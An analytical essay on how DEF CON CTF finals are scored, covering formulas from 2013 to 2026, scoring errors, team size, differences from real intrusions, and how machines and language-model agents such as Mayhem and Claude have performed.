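| Patch only after attacking | 271,506 | 1st |

Never patching scores within 1,478 points of the model, and patching after an attack scores 2,963 points more than the model. Most of the model's improvement therefore probably came from patching less, which a much simpler rule could also have achieved. Patching after an attack presumably meant patching only the 15 programs for which Mechanical Phish had an exploit. That is sensible, since other systems are more likely to be able to exploit a flaw that one system already can.

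The order of the last three rows is uncertain. All the rescorings keep the rivals' actions fixed, although rivals might have attacked differently if Shellphish had stopped patching. Fuzyll also points out that some exploits may have failed only because every rival had patched, and these would have worked on a system that never patched.

The winning margin was 1,464 points. The organizers' measurements of identical, unpatched programs differed between teams by up to 1.6 percentage points, which could be worth about 4,000 points over the contest. Mechanical Phish had the lowest measurements.

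The real winner, Mayhem, patched only ten programs. Brumley (2018), whose company built Mayhem, explains in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* that if a patch added more than 5 percent overhead, it might be better to keep running the flawed program unless an attack seemed likely. Rivals exploited Mayhem 160 times and Mechanical Phish 68 times, counting each program in each round separately, but Mayhem still finished 15,590 points ahead of Mechanical Phish. Mayhem patched so few programs partly because a fault kept it offline for most of the second half.

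## Turning flags and defenses into a score

Mechanical Phish could have moved from third place to second by patching less, because the scoring formula penalized patches. The formula matters as much in finals between people. The table gives the points under three formulas for one hypothetical tick of a twenty-team game with a single service. In that tick, teams A and B both steal C's flag, D's copy of the service is down, and nothing happens to the other sixteen teams.

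| Team | Zero-sum, 2013 | Product, 2016 | Attack and defense counts, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, the thieves | +10 each | 211 each | 1 attack and 1 defense each |
| C, the victim | −18 | 100 | 0 |
| D, whose service is down | −19 | 0 | 1 defense |
| Each of the other sixteen | +1 | 200 | 1 defense |

D has the worst result in 2013 and 2016. In 2018 it does as well as the sixteen teams whose services work.

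### Zero-sum scoring in 2013

Under Legitimate Business Syndicate's rules, each of the twenty teams started with 2,500 points, and points could only move from one team to another. A team that lost a flag lost 19 points, one for each rival. If *N* teams redeemed the flag, each got 19/*N* points, rounded down. When A and B redeem C's flag, they get 9 points each, with one left over. D also loses 19 points for its failed check, and the nineteen teams whose copies work get one each. C is one of those nineteen, so it loses only 18 points overall.

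| Teams that stole the flag | Each gains | Left over |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 4 |
| 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 19 | 1 | 0 |

Splitting points makes an exploit that no other team has very valuable. Such an exploit earns 38 points a tick when used on just two victims, while one that works on all nineteen rivals earns only 19 if ten other teams have it too. A team with a few hours left may do better to look for a new flaw than to copy an attack that half the teams are already using.

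The winner, PPP, earned an average of 7.8 points per stolen flag, according to Roptimus's audit. That is between the payouts for a flag stolen by two teams and one stolen by three, although thefts from teams with few points left pull the average down. PPP also stole 800 more flags than any other team.

The split also affected whether a victim should switch its service off, since it lost the same 19 points either way. Switching off worked against a lone thief, who then got only one point. If ten or more teams were stealing the flag, each got one point whether the service was up or down, so switching off denied them nothing. It also had a small drawback, because each team that had no part in the theft got a point. A team in second place might have accepted that to slow down the leader, but a team in the middle of the table would have fallen further behind its neighbors.

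LegitBS later increased the penalty for downtime. The slides that Genovese showed in January 2016 list "Downtime vs. Being Hacked" as an example of metagaming, or playing the rules instead of the game. By then a team could lose one point per rival to theft in a round, but two points per rival to downtime. With twenty teams, a victim that switched off its service would lose 38 points. If its nineteen rivals shared them equally, a lone thief would get two and finish the round 40 points ahead of the victim. If the victim let the theft happen, the thief would take 19 points from it and finish 38 ahead, so doubling the penalty was just enough to remove the incentive to switch off.

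#### Running out of points

A team whose flags were stolen from all six services every tick would lose 114 points a tick and run out after 22 ticks. Seven teams finished the 2013 final with no points. Stealing a flag could earn 19 points on Friday and none on Sunday. Of the 18,880 flags that teams redeemed, 6,089 (nearly a third) earned no points, apparently because the victims had too few left.

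LegitBS treated scores below fifty as insignificant. Its system processed thefts and failed checks one at a time, so the final score of a team with almost no points left depended on whether a gain or a loss happened to come last.

The rules called for points to stay in a separate bin for each service, so that a team could not lose everything through one bad program. But Roptimus found nothing in the database that linked points to services, and in round 253 a single point passed through all six services. Without bins, a team could lose its whole 2,500 points through one service in 132 ticks, instead of the roughly 417 it would have lost with equal bins. In 2015 and 2017, according to LegitBS, each team's copy of each service started with its own pile.

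Order of the Overflow rejected zero-sum scoring when it took over the contest. It acknowledged that the system stops a leader from endlessly taking points from the same weak teams, but objected that slower teams run out of points, the rankings at the top stop changing, and nobody can say what one flag is worth.

### The product formula of 2016

For 2016, LegitBS adopted the format of DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge. Fuzyll had trouble finding that contest's formula, because the broadcast showed two versions that contradicted each other. A DARPA brochure gave a third, which applies to each service in each round:

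score = availability × security × evaluation × 100

- Availability runs from 0 to 1. It falls if the service loses functions or uses too much time or memory, so this is where performance counts.
- Security is 2 if nobody breaks into the service and 1 if somebody does.
- Evaluation is 1 for a team with no working exploit. It rises toward 2 with the share of rivals the team's exploit works on.

The brochure doesn't define the components. Fuzyll worked them out from the qualifying event's rules, and Team Shellphish later confirmed the account. LegitBS told DEF CON players it would grade them on security, availability and efficiency. This fits the formula, but the DEF CON version may have differed in its details.

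Suppose a team's patch slows its service slightly, giving an availability of 0.95. Nobody breaks in, and the team's own exploit works on seven of its fourteen rivals. The team scores 0.95 × 2 × 1.5 × 100 = 285. If somebody breaks in, the team scores 142.5. If the service goes down, the team scores zero, even though its exploit works on seven rivals.

In 2013 a team kept its stolen points whatever happened to its own copy of the service. Under the product formula, an outage also removes the attack bonus, so the best attackers lose the most when a patch breaks the service. In a round of downtime, a team that is stealing flags from every other team and losing none of its own loses 400 points, while a team that has no exploit and is losing its own flag loses 100. A 5 percent slowdown reduces the first team's score by 20 points a round and the second team's by 5.

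This formula also didn't reward rare exploits the way splitting did. A victim's security fell to 1 whether one team broke in or fourteen did, and every attacker kept its full bonus. If a rival copied an exploit, the original attacker's score didn't fall, but its lead over that rival shrank.

The formula also keeps scores close together. A team that does nothing still earns 100 or 200 points per service, and a perfect team earns 400. In the 2016 final, the last-place team had 63 percent of the winner's points. In 2018, under a different formula, the last-place team had 25 percent.

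### Normalized scoring, 2018 to 2021

Order of the Overflow counted three things separately, including attack and defense. A team got an attack point for each flag it stole. In each tick, it also got a defense point for each service on which another team lost a flag and it did not. The group's 2018 wording could be read to mean that an exploit on any service was enough, but in 2021 the group stated explicitly that it had to be on the same service.

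The third count of points came from King of the Hill. In each tick, the team with the best solution got 10 points, and the next four places got 6, 3, 2 and 1. Tied teams each got the full points for their place. Teams below fifth place got nothing.

The organizers then scaled each count to the best team in that category. The formula in Order of the Overflow's *Final Scores*, from the 2019 final, was:

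score = 400 × *a*/*A* + 400 × *d*/*D* + 200 × *k*/*K*

Here *a*, *d* and *k* are a team's own attack, defense and King of the Hill counts, and *A*, *D* and *K* are the highest counts any team has reached. If any of these highest counts is below 100, the formula uses 100 instead. Without this minimum, the first team to steal a flag would have gone straight to 400 points.

In 2019 the highest counts were 1,442 stolen flags, 213 defense points and 769 King of the Hill points. Tea Deliverers stole 815 flags and had 130 defense points and 459 King of the Hill points. These counts scaled to 226, 244 and 119 points, for a total of about 590 and third place.

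#### What a flag was worth

Dividing the weights by those maximums gives the value of each action in 2019:

| Action | Points in the final score |
|---|---|
| One stolen flag | 0.28 |
| One defense point | 1.88 |
| One tick in first place in a King of the Hill challenge | 2.60 |

Attack and defense had equal weights, but a defense point was worth nearly seven stolen flags because defense points were scarcer. In each tick, a team could steal up to fifteen flags from a service but earn only one defense point there. The ratio resulted from how the teams played, not from a choice by the organizers, and it kept changing until the game ended.

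The ratio matters to a team with the only working exploit. In a sixteen-team game at 2019 values, a lone attacker that steals a flag from each of its fifteen rivals also earns the only defense point awarded on that service, and so gains about six points on every rival. It earns the defense point even if its own copy of the service is unpatched, because no other team knows about the flaw.

If fourteen of the rivals have patched, the attacker steals one flag and gets its defense point, but so does each of the fourteen. The attacker gains 2.2 points relative to its victim and only 0.28 relative to each of the other teams, so most of the benefit goes to teams that had no part in the attack. Once the last victim patches, nobody earns defense points on that service, and patching a flaw that nobody exploits earns none either.

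Leaving a strong team out of an attack to stop it from copying the exploit also puts the attacker at a disadvantage. The attacker gives up one flag a tick, and the rival gains a defense point worth nearly seven flags. Where stealth ports existed, a hidden attack was usually the better choice, because the victim still lost its defense point.

#### When a third team changes the order

Normalizing can also let the team that sets the maximums affect how other teams rank against each other. In 2019, A\*0\*E finished fourth with 564 points and mhackeroni fifth with 556. PPP had set the maximums for attack and defense. If the scale is based on the best of the other fifteen teams instead, with every count unchanged, mhackeroni gets 729 points and A\*0\*E gets 727.

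Neither team has done anything differently. A\*0\*E was ahead on defense and King of the Hill, while mhackeroni was ahead on attack. PPP's lead over the field was bigger in attack than in defense, so it shrank the other teams' differences in attack more than their differences in defense. All the counts would have been different if PPP had not played, but an organizer who uses this formula should still expect a runner-up to notice that its place depended on how well another team did against a third.

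### Runaway scores and the 600-flag limit

A runaway score happens when one team exploits a single service so successfully that it outweighs the rest of the game. Suppose the best attacker has 600 flags and another team has 500. With a weight of 350 for attack, as in 2020, they get 350 and 292 points. The leader then finds a flaw that nobody can patch in another service, and steals 1,200 more flags. It still has 350 points, but the other team falls to 97. The gap has grown from 58 points to 253, although the second team's attacks were as good as before.

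Order of the Overflow did not think this was always bad. But the services tested very different skills, and it worried that a runaway could unintentionally make one skill far more useful than the others.

In 2020, the group's 600-flag limit could close a service after as few as 40 ticks. Without the limit, an attacker could have taken 4,800 flags from one service over the game's roughly 320 ticks. The limit cut that maximum to an eighth and, unlike zero-sum scoring, kept the value of each flag constant.

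However, the limit closed the service to every team. Suppose a second team starts stealing flags from all its rivals 20 ticks after the first. It gets 300 flags before the service closes, and a team that starts after 40 ticks gets none. The limit therefore reduces how much one service counts in the final result, but it can leave slower teams with no flags from that service. It also gives the leading attacker some control over when the service closes, since a team with 590 flags can stop attacking to keep it open, or take the remaining flags before a rival's exploit is ready.

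An organizer could instead leave the service running but stop awarding points to the team that has reached the limit. Slower teams could then catch up, and players could keep exploring a service with several stages. The capped team would have little reason to keep attacking, which would give its victims some relief but leave fewer defense points for everyone else.

### Rescoring the 2018 final

For 2020 and 2021, Order of the Overflow changed the weights for attack, defense and King of the Hill from 40/40/20 to 35/35/30. Order of the Overflow's *DEF CON CTF 2018* (2018) lists all three components of every team's score, so readers can rescore that game under the later weights by cutting the attack and defense components by an eighth and raising the King of the Hill component by half.

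| Team | Attack | Defense | King of the Hill | Published total | Total at 35/35/30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEFKOR00T | 400.0 | 376.6 | 163.7 | 940 | 925.02 |
| PPP | 314.3 | 400.0 | 200.0 | 914 | 924.97 |
| HITCON | 214.8 | 327.9 | 183.8 | 726 | 750.59 |
| A0E | 275.1 | 400.0 | 37.2 | 712 | 646.51 |
| Sauercloud | 175.3 | 331.5 | 165.9 | 672 | 692.27 |
| Tea Deliverers | 229.5 | 349.6 | 37.6 | 616 | 563.12 |

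Under the later weights, DEFKOR00T's lead over PPP falls from 26 points to about 0.05. The published totals are whole numbers, so the scoreboard would have shown a tie at 925. The score components imply that DEFKOR00T stole 2,421 flags and PPP 1,902. One more flag would have added 0.14 points to PPP's score and won it the contest. PPP would also have won if the King of the Hill weight had been 30.1 percent instead of 30.

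Sauercloud would have passed A0E and finished 46 points ahead of it. A0E tied for the best defense in the game and stole many more flags than Sauercloud, but did poorly in King of the Hill. Lower down, Samurai was one point behind RPISEC in the published table and would have been 36 points ahead.

Switching to weights that most people would find equally reasonable was enough to erase a 26-point lead. That doesn't mean PPP nearly deserved to win, because the teams knew the actual weights when they decided what to work on. If King of the Hill had been worth 30 percent, DEFKOR00T would probably have put more people on it, and A0E almost certainly would have.

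### The Nautilus years and 2026

It is unclear how the Nautilus Institute turned flags into points. The published totals offer a few clues:

| Year | Winner | Second place, share of winner's score | Tenth place, share of winner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 24,394 | 94% | 75% |
| 2024 | 5,943 | 86% | 41% |
| 2025 | 976,068 | 86% | 31% |

The figures are from CTFtime (2022), CTFtime (2024) and CTFtime (2025). The totals are far above 1,000, the most a team could score under Order of the Overflow's formula, so Nautilus did not keep that scale. The winning total was 164 times larger in 2025 than in 2024, which is hard to explain unless the value of a flag or a defense changed. The wider spread is weaker evidence of a new formula, because different services and teams could also have caused it.

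Less is known about scoring in 2026. The Birds' rebate for recovered flags suggests that a theft took points from the victim, whereas under Order of the Overflow's rules a theft only stopped the victim from earning a defense point. The rebate does not show how the Birds weighted attack, defense and King of the Hill.

### Scoring errors and their repair

In 2018, a bug made the organizers, Order of the Overflow, miscalculate defense points for two days. After PPP noticed the bug, the organizers called a meeting of team captains, showed them the faulty code, and presented corrected scores, according to their later account. The top six teams kept their ranks, but some lower-ranked teams changed places.

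The organizers could correct the scores because the bug affected only the calculation. The record of who had stolen which flag was intact, so they could run it through the corrected code, as Order of the Overflow explained to the teams at the time. They could not undo decisions that teams had made while looking at the wrong standings, which may have led some to focus on the wrong rival.

In 2013, the points left over from uneven splits were supposed to go back into the game, but a logic error kept them in the organizers' own account. By the end, 7,628 of the 50,000 points were stuck there. LegitBS left them there, arguing that the error had affected all teams equally and that the teams had "played the game as implemented". It did restore stolen flags that had expired because of a network fault, since that fault had hurt some teams much more than others.

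The second argument is good, but the first is doubtful. When only one team stole a flag, no points were left over, but when ten teams did, 9 of the 19 points were. The error therefore hurt teams with widely shared exploits more than teams with exploits of their own. It might also have affected the standings. With an hour to play, fewer than 240 points separated second place from third, and the undistributed points totaled more than thirty times that gap. Roptimus wondered whether fractions of a point would have been simpler. LegitBS later gave the remainders to a hidden team of its own, and by 2016 Genovese was promising in slides to redistribute them fairly.

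The 2016 error was in the game itself. LegitBS had told some teams that the system would run each uploaded exploit again in later rounds, but it did not. LegitBS noticed this during the convention and corrected the scores afterward by running the game a second time, which took longer than expected. The second run was possible because teams had uploaded their programs and exploits instead of launching attacks from their own computers, as in an ordinary final. But it kept the teams' original decisions. A team that saw an attack only once may have decided that a patch wasn't worth a failed round, and then lost points in the second run to an attack it thought had stopped.

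#### Keeping the events apart from the points

Rescoring is easier with the kind of database that LegitBS recommends, which keeps events separate from points. The event records list what happened, for example that B redeemed C's flag in round 40 or that D failed a check. The point records list the resulting score changes, for example that B gained 9 points and C lost 19. If the splitting rule turns out to be wrong, the organizers can delete the point records and recalculate them from the events.

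The 2013 database recorded each theft and the points it transferred, but only the result of each failed check. Roptimus worked out that about 12,400 points had probably moved between teams only through failed checks, and the database recorded none of those transfers.

The written rules did not fill the gap, because they could be read in two ways. Suppose ten teams fail a check and ten pass. If the system handles the failures one at a time, it splits 19 points among the ten passing teams for each failure and rounds each share down from 1.9 to 1, so each passing team gets 10 points in total. If the system first pools all 190 points, each passing team gets 19. Roptimus used the pooled version to replay the whole game. PPP still won easily, with 14,451 points, but More Smoked Leet Chicken came second, and the official runner-up, Men in Black Hats, came fourth. The different ranking is probably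 an error in the replay rather than in the official result, since Roptimus had to guess at several rules, but nobody outside LegitBS could have settled the question from the database alone.

LegitBS also recommends practicing with backups during the game, because a correction script is much safer to try on a copy. It showed teams full scores on Friday, only the rankings on Saturday and nothing on Sunday, to keep them interested and leave room for an upset. Hiding the standings also let the organizers make last-minute corrections on Sunday without publicly taking a place away from anyone.

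## What a high finish shows about a team

Even a correctly calculated score combines several abilities, and teams can reach similar totals in different ways. In 2018, DEFKOR00T won with the best attack score. PPP, Carnegie Mellon University's team, came second with the best King of the Hill score and a tie for the best defense.

### Reading programs and writing exploits

Teams usually get the services as compiled machine code, without the source, and have to work out what each program does, which is called reverse engineering. This earns no points directly, but a team needs it to find a flaw, write an exploit or repair a service without breaking it. According to SRLabs, one 2025 program contained more than ten challenges in three megabytes of code with the function names removed.

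Organizers can make this skill matter more by choosing a system nobody has seen before. When they introduced a processor with nine-bit bytes in 2017, teams had no ready-made tools for it. Even so, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues recall that by the end of the game teams were producing very complex exploits and sophisticated patches, some partly automated. PPP won that final and the one before it, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins Fourth Straight, Record Ninth Overall DEF CON*, so its lead did not depend only on tools for familiar processors.

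The finals test a narrower range of skills than the qualifier. The Overseers Collective complains that the finals focus overwhelmingly on compiled programs, so a team's web specialists may have only one service to work on and its cryptographers may help only with parts of others. This may be one reason why qualifying results are an imperfect guide to results in the final. Samurai, for example, won the 2018 qualifier but finished 11th of 24 in the final.

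The attack score is better evidence of original exploits in some years than in others. In 2018 and 2019, the organizers withheld network traffic until late in each service's life, so teams had little chance to copy an attack while it was still valuable. DEFKOR00T probably won in 2018 because of the exploits it wrote. It stole 519 more flags than PPP and finished 26 points ahead, although PPP scored 60 more points in the other two categories combined.

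A high attack score is weaker evidence of a team's skill at writing exploits when victims can see attacks immediately. In their bid to run the finals, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues objected that replaying recorded traffic earned almost as many points as writing the exploit, because every team ran the same program. They proposed compiling separate versions of some services for each team, with a different memory layout or even for a different processor. A team would then have to understand a stolen exploit before using it on anyone else. But the organizers would have to write a working exploit for every version, and some teams might still get a version that was easier to attack.

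### Patching and reading traffic

Defense points and penalties for failed checks reward fast, safe patches. According to LegitBS, teams that attacked well but neglected defense in 2013 lost points faster than they could win them back. Good defense alone was not enough for a high finish either. In Order of the Overflow's published 2018 scores, the team pasten ranked eleventh in defense but finished 23rd because it stole only about 12 flags all weekend.

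When a team finds a bug late, patching it can also be quicker than exploiting it. With 40 minutes left in the 2018 finals, Hume and teammates knew enough about reeducation to attack it, but ran out of time to finish the exploit. They did submit a seven-byte patch.

There is less evidence that reading traffic has decided a final. Reading traffic lets a team copy exploits, and in 2026 it also earned rebates on stolen flags. Georgia Tech lists Kevin Stevens's rebate program among the contributions to Blue Water's victory but does not say how many points it recovered. Blue Water won by 123,306 points, so the program would have had to recover a great many points to change the result.

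### Automation, coordination and stamina

The flags change every tick, so with eleven rivals and five-minute ticks, a team has to run each exploit at least 132 times an hour to collect them all. That would be tedious by hand, so Friendly Maltese Citizens wrote a script for it. SRLabs mentions a free tool, ataka, that does much the same.

A small failure in an automation script can matter a great deal. In 2018, Samurai planned to lock every other attacker out of the web service bew, but its automated attack failed with an error in the first minute of play. The team had not automated the fix for its own server, and it captured far fewer flags than it had hoped.

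Coordination matters because several services run at once, each with its own flags. Friendly Maltese Citizens used a separate chat channel for each challenge and a shared notebook for ideas and exploits. A 2018 King of the Hill challenge, doublethink, depended on coordination more directly. Teams had to write one four-kilobyte block of code that printed a flag on as many different types of processor as possible. Samurai's players wrote code for the processors separately and then struggled to combine it. They reached five processors and had unused code for four more, while PPP reached eight.

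Stamina helps because services stay in play overnight. Hume worked two consecutive 20-hour days. When the 2020 final moved online, Order of the Overflow divided it into four eight-hour shifts with nine hours between them, partly to reduce the risk of somebody collapsing "(again)" from hacking too hard.

It is hard to show that stamina has won a final. PPP took more than a thousand points in the last hour of 2013, and its alliance pulled away from its rivals in the final hours of 2025. But a late surge could also come from exploits the team finished overnight, or from having enough people for some to sleep.

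### The complaint about large teams

The Overseers Collective argued in its 2025 bid that the finals reward headcount more than teamwork. A team can split into groups that each take one service and barely talk to each other, so a larger team can cover more services and score more points. Organizers then add services to keep the game difficult, which makes extra people even more useful. Small teams can't keep up, so they merge just for this event.

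SuperFashi, who led the bid, had helped create Blue Water in 2022 by merging two teams, so the complaint doesn't come only from people who lost to merged teams.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had described the opposite trend eight years earlier. They thought the game had moved away from "armies of relatively unskilled labor" as organizers replaced many easy services with a few hard ones. Both could be right, since harder services make unskilled players less useful but don't stop a team from adding skilled ones. They wrote that a typical final had five to eight services. If five people can usefully work on each, a team needs 25 to 40 players to cover them all, and twice as many to keep going while half sleep.

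Winning teams have been large. The photograph in Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon’s Hacking Team Wins Third Straight, Record Eighth Overall DEF CON* (2024) shows about 50 people from Maple Mallard Magistrates, the alliance of PPP and two other groups. The 2025 photograph shows about 60. But merging teams does not guarantee a high finish. KuK Hofhackerei drew players from five Austrian universities, according to TU Wien Informatics' *KuK Hofhackerei is back from DEF CON!* (2025), and finished ninth of twelve.

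PPP played under its own name from 2013 to 2021, winning five finals and coming second in the other four. It then played in the alliance from 2022 to 2025 and won all four finals. This is only weak evidence that the merger helped, because a team with a five-in-nine chance of winning each final would win four in a row about one time in ten. PPP's rivals were also merging during those years.

Limits on team size have not worked well. In 2019, Order of the Overflow threatened to disqualify any team with more than eight people at its table, but let the rest of the team play from anywhere else.

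#### Service life and prepared tools

The Overseers Collective also objects that teams can't know how long a service will last. Suppose two equally good teams each concentrate on a different service. If the organizers retire the first team's service after eight hours and leave the other running for another day, the second team scores far more without having made a better decision. Services that stay open overnight also create what the bid calls "CTF homework", since a team that sleeps falls behind one that doesn't.

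Newcomers are also at a disadvantage because veterans know how the organizers' systems tend to behave and have software ready for them. Even veterans can wrongly predict how those systems will behave. In 2025 the organizers assigned random network ports to each team's services instead of the fixed ports used in earlier years, and teams had to rewrite their attack software on the first morning.

The Overseers Collective responded with a new format in which each team would move a single marker around a map. A team could download a service, read its traffic or upload patches and exploits only while the marker was within a minute's travel of it. Uploaded exploits would keep running after the marker left. The map would shrink on a published schedule, and a service would close when the edge passed it. A service halfway to the center would be two hours' travel from the start and would close after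 five hours. Each day would bring a new map, so nobody would have old services to work on overnight.

A large team would have to agree on where to go, and would lose points if its groups pulled in different directions. The Overseers Collective conceded in its bid that a large team could still solve more challenges, but expected the single marker to limit how many of those solutions earned points. The Collective also planned to run every team's exploits on its own machines and publish all the code at least a month beforehand.

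The Overseers Collective's *Theoretical Analysis* (2025) tested the idea by simulating 500 contests among twelve teams. It gave each team a single skill number, and a team two standard deviations above average worked twice as fast as an average one. The most skilled team won 429 of the contests, and the correlation between skill rank and final rank was 0.89.

This suggests that the map would not add much luck, but the simulation doesn't test the complaint about headcount, because its teams have no size. It also gives King of the Hill ties to the more skilled team, which raises the correlation a little. The Overseers Collective compares the result with soccer, where the correlation between FIFA's rankings and men's World Cup results was 0.43. But FIFA's rankings only estimate skill, whereas the simulation uses each team's exact skill.

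### Are tools and teamwork part of the skill?

Some finalists think the point of the contest is to reward good tools and long practice as a team. Josh Wang, whose team SuperDiceCode came third in 2025, told Georgia Tech that attack-defense games are interesting partly because they reward "good competitor infrastructure and tooling". Erye Hernandez of PPP told Carnegie Mellon University that many of the team's veterans have known each other for a long time and can depend on each other. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues said in their bid that they wanted the finals to show off the best tools and automation as well as the best hackers.

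This reply is a good one when a team has built its own tools or learned over years to divide up a problem quickly, because professional attackers and defenders depend on both. Newcomers can also close part of the gap with free tools such as Tulip and ataka. The reply is weaker when the advantage comes from knowing one organizer's habits, which has no use outside the contest. It also doesn't address the complaint that some big teams are really several small ones sharing a name. The Overseers Collective did not want to penalize a large team that works well together.

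A team's high finish is little evidence of any one member's skill. Hume, a programmer with no experience of writing exploits, played for Samurai the year the team won the qualifier.

### How far to trust the ranking

A\*0\*E beat PPP by 970 points to 968 in 2020, in a game where stale flags affected both teams. The organizers' other mistakes could also have changed the margin by two points, so the result is poor evidence that A\*0\*E was the better team. But HITCON finished third, 127 points behind PPP, and only much bigger errors could have closed that gap.

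Teams aren't always good judges of how much an error hurt them. Order of the Overflow recalls that one team was extremely upset in 2018 about a service that the organizers' computers could not run properly. The team was not the first to write an exploit for the service, and the organizers think it was almost certainly not the worst affected.

Repeated results are more convincing. The table shows the eight teams that played in all three finals from 2018 to 2020 under recognizable names.

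| Team | 2018, of 24 | 2019, of 16 | 2020, of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPP | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| HITCON and partners | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| A\*0\*E | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Tea Deliverers | 6 | 3 | 4 |
| mhackeroni | 7 | 5 | 13 |
| Samurai | 11 | 6 | 6 |
| r3kapig | 18 | 10 (tied) | 14 |
| Shellphish | 24 | 10 (tied) | 7 |

The same four teams took the top four places in 2019 and 2020. Among the eight teams that played in both years, the rank correlation is 0.77, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relationship. Among the twelve that played in both 2018 and 2019, it is 0.85. These are small samples, and some teams changed partners, but the results are far from random. A single team's rank can still change a lot, as when mhackeroni fell from fifth to thirteenth.

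The 2020 result was close, but A\*0\*E won again the next year under the name Katzebin, according to Order of the Overflow, and PPP was second again.

The four wins from 2022 to 2025 are stronger evidence still. If twelve teams were equally good, the chance that one of them would win all four finals would be 1 in 1,728. PPP also finished first or second in every final from 2013 to 2025, under three organizers who scored the game very differently. This makes it less likely that the alliance won four times only because it suited the rules of the one organizer who ran those finals.

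A ranking can be consistent and still measure something other than hacking skill. If team size decided the finals, the biggest teams would also win year after year. Language may matter too. Order of the Overflow describes players "fuzzing the organizers", or asking questions in the hope that an answer will give something away, which favors teams that speak good English.

### Compared with a real intrusion

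The finals leave out much of what an attacker has to do when breaking into an organization.

| | In the finals | In a real intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Organizers publish the addresses | The attacker has to find exposed systems |
| Software | Every team starts with the same program, and the attacker has a copy | Versions and settings differ, and the attacker may have no copy |
| Flaws | Organizers put them there | There may be none that the attacker can find |
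| After the break-in | The attacker usually just reads the flag | The attacker may have to move through several more machines |
| Detection | The victim may copy the exploit | The victim may shut the attacker out or call the police |

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues considered these gaps a serious weakness. They pointed to the hacker Phineas Fisher, who nearly destroyed the surveillance company Hacking Team in 2015 with a carefully planned intrusion, and wrote that contests had left this kind of work almost completely unexplored. They also noted that attackers of modern browsers and phones must chain several exploits, first to take over one process and then to escape its restrictions.

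The organizers planned to add some of this gradually, starting with services that a team could reach only by breaking into others and ending with a dollhouse full of connected devices, with flags on hidden screens. But if a team patched the outermost service, nobody could reach anything behind it, so the organizers might have to forbid that patch or open another way in. They also doubted that large real programs would make good challenges, because players would get lost in irrelevant code.

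Players occasionally use techniques that the organizers leave out of the contest. Samurai's attack on bew also changed the pages of any server it controlled, so that when a visitor switched to another window, the page turned into a copy of the official scoreboard advertising a new challenge. Running the download would have given Samurai control of the visitor's computer. One team downloaded it but apparently never ran it, and several asked the organizers why the new challenge was missing from the projector screens. Fooling people like this is common in real intrusions, but it earned Samurai no points by itself.

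The technical skills carry over best to security work outside the contest. A finalist has to find flaws in unfamiliar compiled code, write exploits that work on a computer somebody else controls, and recognize an attack among large amounts of ordinary traffic. Any defender benefits from knowing how to repair a program without breaking it, and attackers outside the contest study patches too. Some of the tools also carry over. Members of the Order of the Overflow helped create angr and radare2, two widely used programs for analyzing compiled code.

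Defenders in the finals get less practice at the rest of the job. They know which programs contain flaws and when the attacks will start and stop, and since 2018 the organizers have usually looked after the machines. A company's defenders may first have to find out that they own a vulnerable machine.

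## How machines and AI agents have done so far

In August 2016, Mayhem became the first autonomous system to play against the human teams, taking one of the fifteen places in the finals. It had just won the Cyber Grand Challenge, DARPA's contest for machines. Since 2025, most of the interest has been in agents built on language models. These agents run a command, read the result and decide what to do next, with or without a person watching.

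Some of these systems have played live attack-defense games, while others have only solved puzzles. A good result in one format is weak evidence of how a system would do in the other.

### Mayhem's last place

Mayhem finished last with 72,047 points, while the winner, PPP, had 113,555. The fourteenth-place team was only 1,321 points ahead. Shellphish, whose machine had come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge, finished tenth with 78,044. LegitBS reported that Mayhem pulled ahead of human teams many times during the game.

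The scores make Mayhem look closer to the winner than it was, because the 2016 formula gave points even to an idle team. The moments when Mayhem was ahead are better evidence that it could compete, but LegitBS doesn't say how long they lasted or which teams it led.

LegitBS had also rebuilt the whole game so that a machine could play it:

| | Earlier finals | 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | A wide mix of formats | One format, for one type of processor |
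| What a program could do | Use files and most of the system's functions | Make a few system calls and open no files |
| Installing a patch | The team logged in and replaced the program | The team uploaded it to the scoring system |
| Attacking | The team ran its own exploits | The team uploaded exploits and the organizers ran them |

The programs ran on DECREE, an environment that DARPA had created for its contest. A DECREE program always does the same thing when it starts in the same state and receives the same input. This makes automatic analysis much easier, because a tool can run the program thousands of times and attribute any change in its behavior to the input. Mayhem could also download programs and upload patches with the same commands it had used in DARPA's contest. In an ordinary final, it would have had to log in to an unfamiliar machine and work out what was running there, and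 probably couldn't have played at all.

The human teams got some help too. LegitBS announced the plan at the end of the 2015 convention, having already put two DECREE programs in that year's qualifier. It told teams about a practice simulator and encouraged them to build their own automatic tools. Mayhem's opponents therefore had a year to prepare for its format, and some presumably had automation of their own.

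Mayhem came slightly behind the weakest human finalists in a game designed around machines. LegitBS expected the technology to become a regular part of these contests. But any system that could only analyze DECREE programs would have failed on the nine-bit processor that the group introduced the following year.

### Language models on the 2025 services

Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that teams solved two challenges at the August 2025 final with major help from language models, but that the models weren't particularly useful for the rest. One of the two was probably ico, which a language model solved with little human help, according to Wil Gibbs, a player.

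Two challenges are a small part of a final in which a single program could contain more than ten. Rivals could also replay captured attacks that year, so a team whose model found the first exploit could have lost much of its lead within a few ticks. Both factors make it hard to estimate from the final standings how much AI helped any team.

### Claude as a live defender

In March 2025, Anthropic's language model Claude competed in the western regional round of the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend computer systems against live human attackers and do not attack each other. Claude placed sixth of nine teams over 16 hours of play, according to Anthropic.

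That is a respectable result against attackers from qualified college teams, who could change their methods. But such a contest tests about half of what a DEF CON finalist does, because defenders don't need to write exploits or worry about rivals stealing them.

By 2026, AI systems were competing on both sides of the same regional contest. *When the Swarm Met the Swarm* (qweary, 2026) recounts two days of running an attack system called Swarnam against opponents including student teams and a defense made up entirely of Claude agents.

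### Twenty-three short games between agents

The most detailed figures on agents that both attack and defend come from Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*. They ran 23 games between two AI teams on Hack The Box, a commercial training platform. Each team had one attacking agent and one defending agent, all using Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025.

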